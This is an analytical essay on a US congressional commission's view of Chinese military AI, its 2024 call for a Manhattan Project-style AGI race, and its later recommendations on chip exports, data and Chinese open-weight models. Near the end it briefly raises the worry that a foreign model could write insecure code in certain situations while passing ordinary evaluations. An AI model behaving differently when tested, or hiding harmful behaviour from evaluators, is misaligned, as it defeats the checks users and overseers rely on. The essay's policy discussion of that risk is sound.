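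He was least certain about political control. The Communist Party wants an army that obeys, and even experts can't fully explain why a modern AI model gives a particular answer. Commanders might distrust a system they can't predict, or Chinese leaders might decide to trust a machine they can program more than a general.

Lim (2026) took up this second possibility in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, after Xi had removed most of his top command. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. That left only Xi and one career discipline inspector on the commission Xi had appointed in 2022. Lim argued that Xi's distrust of his commanders caused both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI.

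Meanwhile the army's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, kept saying that humans hold final authority over operations that use AI. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles, published from January 2018 to June 2026, for phrases such as "the commander decides". The number that said this explicitly rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper accepts that machines may act within set limits while a commander can intervene, but it says that only a human can bear responsibility for war.

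Much of the increase reflects growing coverage of the subject. Articles that linked AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so mentions of the promise grew only slightly faster. Lim also acknowledged the limits of the counts. Nothing appears in the newspaper without official approval, so it is a good record of the PLA's stated position but a poor guide to what officers believe or do. Outsiders can't learn from it how much a particular drone is allowed to decide.

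Lim's explanation for the turn to AI is harder to accept in full. The PLA was writing about intelligent weapons in 2011, long before these purges, and had military reasons for wanting them. The loss of experienced commanders matters more for how the PLA will use AI than for why it wants the technology. If AI recommends an absurd plan, an officer who has run large operations may notice the problem, but a less experienced one may approve the plan, and the PLA could still truthfully say that a human had made the decision.

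### How military AI could lead to escalation

Some of the dangers Stokes described don't depend on very advanced AI. Leaders may send a drone where they would not risk a pilot, and the other side may see this as a provocation. Greater autonomy adds the risk that a malfunction or software error starts an incident neither government wanted.

Using AI in command could also leave leaders less time to think or give them bad information. If each side believes that the other can quickly disable its communications, both have a reason to strike while they can still give orders. Stokes called this "use or lose" pressure. Better testing would not remove it, because it could arise even if the AI worked as intended.

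The gravest case involves nuclear weapons. AI might one day combine data from many sensors to track mobile missiles and submarines, which countries rely on to survive a first strike. A government that feared losing them might fire early in a crisis. Stokes described these uses as still theoretical in 2024 but possibly feasible in the medium term. Chinese experts worry about the United States having the same capability, and Stokes thought this might be one reason China is building more warheads.

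American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in May 2024, but as of the commission's November 2025 report, the two countries' armed forces had not discussed it with each other at any level.

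## How did the assessment shape the commission's calls for US spending on AI?

In November 2024, nine months after Stokes testified, the commission asked Congress to pay for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at any mental task. The commission's evidence on the PLA gives fair support for spending on military AI, but much weaker support for this proposal.

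USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* recommends that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners put this first among the ten recommendations they considered most important, out of 32 in total. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

### What the commission asked for

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled the best human engineers would meet the first description but not the second. Congress could therefore fund the programme for years without an agreed test of success, whereas the scientists of the original Manhattan Project could check whether a bomb exploded.

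One of the two specific actions the commissioners named was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". Congress normally votes money a year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise a company steady business. A multiyear contract lets the company borrow to build a data centre that will take years to pay for itself. The commission gave no budget for the programme and didn't say which agency should run it.

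The other action was for the defense secretary to give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. DX is the highest US defense priority rating, and American suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. Suppose a transformer manufacturer has orders from a city utility and from an AI data centre with a DX rating. The data centre gets its transformers first and the city waits, but the factory still makes the same number. The rating also has limited reach abroad, because American law can't compel a factory in Taiwan to rearrange its orders. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, as the commission noted in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the third chapter of the 2024 report.

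### From the PLA to AGI

The argument for the programme should be in Chapter 3. The USCC started from the claim that whichever country gains a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. China's leaders were seeking such a lead, and in 2017 they adopted a plan to make the country a leader in AI by 2030. The PLA wanted to use AI to find American forces and to make decisions faster than they do. The United States was ahead in chips, computing power and models, but China was investing heavily to catch up.

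Each of these steps has some evidence behind it, but the military evidence is about specialized AI. The commissioners relied on a study of almost 2,000 PLA contracts from April to November 2020, of which 119 appeared to involve AI directly. Of those, 38 per cent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 per cent for intelligence and surveillance, and 16 per cent for maintenance and logistics. Only five contracts were for command and control. The commissioners warned that the data were dated and preceded ChatGPT. They also described a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which the PLA showed at an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. Better batteries and vision would make that machine more dangerous, even if it were not smarter than every human.

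After the recommendation, the commissioners didn't mention AGI again in their account of AI competition or in the chapter's closing section on the implications for the United States. In that section they called for regular reviews of export controls and raised concerns about cloud computing and open models. The recommendation assumes that AGI is achievable soon, that the first country to build it would stay ahead, and that a government programme would build it faster than the companies already trying. The commissioners didn't argue for any of these assumptions.

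Some of the commission's own evidence also makes the emergency look less urgent. Industry insiders had told the *New York Times* that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. The commissioners could have argued that this was the time to extend the American lead, but they didn't. They also criticized waste in China's state-directed research and then proposed a large state programme of their own. They could reply that theirs would pay private companies, while Beijing relies heavily on state-owned ones.

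The USCC's proposal for a Manhattan Project in AI also shows signs of haste. The commission wrote that a model called "ChatGPT-3" had surprised China's AI industry in late 2022, but no such model existed. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The error is awkward but doesn't affect the argument.

### Is China trying to build AGI?

*U.S. commission proposes Manhattan Project-style strategy for AGI to compete against China* reports the reasons commissioners gave Reuters for the proposal. Jacob Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI, and that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power. This was the premise missing from chapter 3, but Helberg's statement isn't evidence for it.

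Helberg had co-chaired the February 2024 hearing on which the chapter drew and had publicly urged the US military to adopt AI faster. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. The proposed contracts could have benefited companies like Palantir, so readers had reason to want better evidence than his word. None of this proves he wrote the recommendation, and eleven other commissioners approved the report. Commissioner Mike Kuiken also explained in an interview, *The China Commission's Report*, that hearings have co-chairs from both parties.

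The commission could have cited some real evidence of Chinese interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, an important Chinese lab, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Neither statement establishes that China has a state programme to build AGI first.

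Kyle Chan, a researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, testified in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* is compatible with his testimony, describing Chinese developers as competing in other ways because of both limits on their industry and Beijing's policy focus. If a shortage of chips is part of the reason Chinese labs put less into the largest models, their priorities could change once they have more chips.

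There is even less evidence that AGI is a military goal. The PLA's published goals are faster targeting, drone swarms and tools to assist command, and the Chinese Communist Party's insistence on political control gives it reason to be wary of a machine more intelligent than its generals. In March 2026, Luong repeated the commission's definition of AGI among the key concepts at the front of *Two Loops*, a later commission paper, but her argument was about low-cost models and factory data.

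### What the witnesses advised

Stokes's policy advice in 2024 was more modest. He wanted Washington to slow Chinese military AI by restricting technology, gather better intelligence on it, and pursue international norms and talks with Beijing that would make accidents less likely. This advice follows closely from his findings, because if nobody outside China can say how much autonomy the PLA's weapons have, better intelligence, which costs far less than a Manhattan Project, is an obvious thing to fund.

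Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding both testified at the 2019 hearing on military-civil fusion, where Ding advised against overrating Chinese AI. The USCC later cited *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 article they wrote with Jenny Xiao. It concerned WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model advertised as having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. The three argued that more parameters don't make a better system without more data and computing power to match. They added that the researchers who questioned the model had helped it look stronger.

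The commission also cited a study by Jeffrey Ding that found China had a large "diffusion deficit", meaning it struggled to spread AI through its universities and companies. Ding has long argued that national power depends more on how widely a country uses a technology than on who invents it. If he is right, public money would probably be better spent on training engineers and getting AI into ordinary firms and military units than on racing to one breakthrough. The commission did not explain why its first recommendation favored such a race despite this research.

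### Arguments over a Manhattan Project for AI

Money may be the least useful thing Washington can offer AI development. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money. The four American technology companies in Luong's comparison spent more than ten times that inflation-adjusted figure on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Private investors have a strong reason to fund AI, which they mostly lacked for the atomic bomb in 1942.

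Defenders can reply that companies also need things only governments control. Helberg told Reuters that energy infrastructure was a bottleneck and that faster permits for data centres would help. This is sensible, but it supports reforming permits and power lines more than it supports a programme to acquire AGI.

Another objection is that the programme could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers how a rival would respond to an American bid for AI strong enough to secure lasting dominance. If Beijing believed that the United States was months away from such AI, it might think it safer to hack the data centres or sabotage their power supply than to wait. The paper argues that a government crash programme would be hard to hide and would invite this response.

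The danger of sabotage would remain even if Congress did nothing, because a private lab close to AGI would be just as threatening to Beijing. Sabotage also requires Beijing to judge how close the Americans are, which is difficult even for people inside the labs. This objection is hard to reconcile with Chan's, because if Chinese leaders don't care much about AGI, they have little reason to attack an American attempt to build it. Both objections can hold only if the American programme persuades them to care, which is possible. AlphaGo shocked China's AI industry, and a US government project named after the effort to build the atomic bomb would be harder to ignore.

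In 2024, the commission left out the best argument for urgency, which rests on recursive self-improvement, or AI doing the research that produces better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, makes this idea central to the debate over US technology controls. If the process speeds up as models improve, a lead of a few months could grow into one that a rival can't close, and being first would matter a great deal. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it doesn't depend on the PLA having any interest in AI, so evidence about Chinese drones and contracts neither strengthens nor weakens it.

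Chinese readers may see the proposal as another hostile act by an unfriendly body. The news site Guancha called the commission hawkish and accused it of hype over its 2026 paper on Chinese data. In the same article, Denis Simon said Beijing sees the commission as a policy actor, and he pointed to its years of recommendations for closer scrutiny of Chinese technology policy, supply chains, AI and scientific cooperation. Kuiken partly supports this view in *The China Commission's Report*, where he said that Congress created the commission to watch the executive branch as well as China, and that it talks regularly with senior officials. Beijing's description is accurate, but it isn't much of a criticism, because the commission is legally required to give policy advice. That role is still a reason to check whether each recommendation follows from the evidence, and the one on AGI doesn't.

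### From AGI to chips, data and open models

The commission's priorities looked different a year later. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a plan to combine several export control and sanctions offices in one agency. The commission also asked Congress to establish and fund a new initiative, this time for quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

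The commission wanted a "policy of denial" to replace the existing "presumption of denial" for controlled chip exports to China. Under a presumption, officials normally refuse a licence, but an exporter can try to persuade them. A policy of denial would bar the sale of chips that officials judged potentially harmful to national security. Chinese customers could use other advanced chips only through the cloud, and exporters would have to vet those customers and report suspicious activity. Renting lets a chip's owner cut off a customer, which is impossible once the chip is in China, but this works only if the owner knows who the customer is.

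In 2024 the USCC reported that iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company on a US blacklist, had been renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. An Australian company had set up a cloud service with the newer H100, at least partly for Chinese customers. The commissioners noted that Washington had no comprehensive authority to restrict such access. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 aimed at this gap.

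The commission's 2026 recommendations included requiring exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that their sales would not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needed, Radio Free Asia reported. The requirement would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them. It would complement the DX rating, which would give American AI orders priority, by keeping Chinese orders from displacing them.

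The commission had also given data a higher priority. In August 2026 Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", as quoted by Guancha. By November the strategy had become an "American Data Initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages its data and recognizes it as an asset. The commission also wanted data brokers to get people's consent before selling their information. Under its proposal, brokers could not send sensitive data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, even with consent.

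In 2024 the commissioners worried that Chinese companies were building on free American open-weight models, but two years later their concern was American companies using free Chinese ones. They proposed independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models used in critical infrastructure, national security work and systems with sensitive personal data. They also proposed more disclosure of where models come from.

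This would not affect many current uses. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, had used Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. It would still go further than the federal government's voluntary safety review, which apparently excluded open-weight models in August 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group for smaller technology companies.

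A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China. The remaining worry is how the model behaves, such as whether it writes insecure code in certain situations. But the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that ordinary evaluations may miss such behavior, so a Chinese model could pass its assessment and still be unsafe. The committees' first group of recommendations was to build an American alternative, because no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance. This call for AI investment is clearly connected to the evidence, since the investigators had asked companies why they chose Chinese models.

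### What became of the AGI proposal

Radio Free Asia's summary of the 2026 recommendations doesn't mention an AGI programme, though it doesn't describe all thirty. The proposal may still be on the list, but it is no longer the most prominent one.

The Trump administration adopted some of the commission's language. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research using AI, federal data and government supercomputers, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The programme doesn't set AGI as its goal. In July 2025 the Pentagon had also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These brought leading AI companies into defence work, as the commission wanted, but the sums were tiny compared with what the companies were spending themselves.

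Congress was more cautious about AGI. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee's duties include examining what America's adversaries are doing in the field. The commission had proposed the race to AGI without first establishing this.
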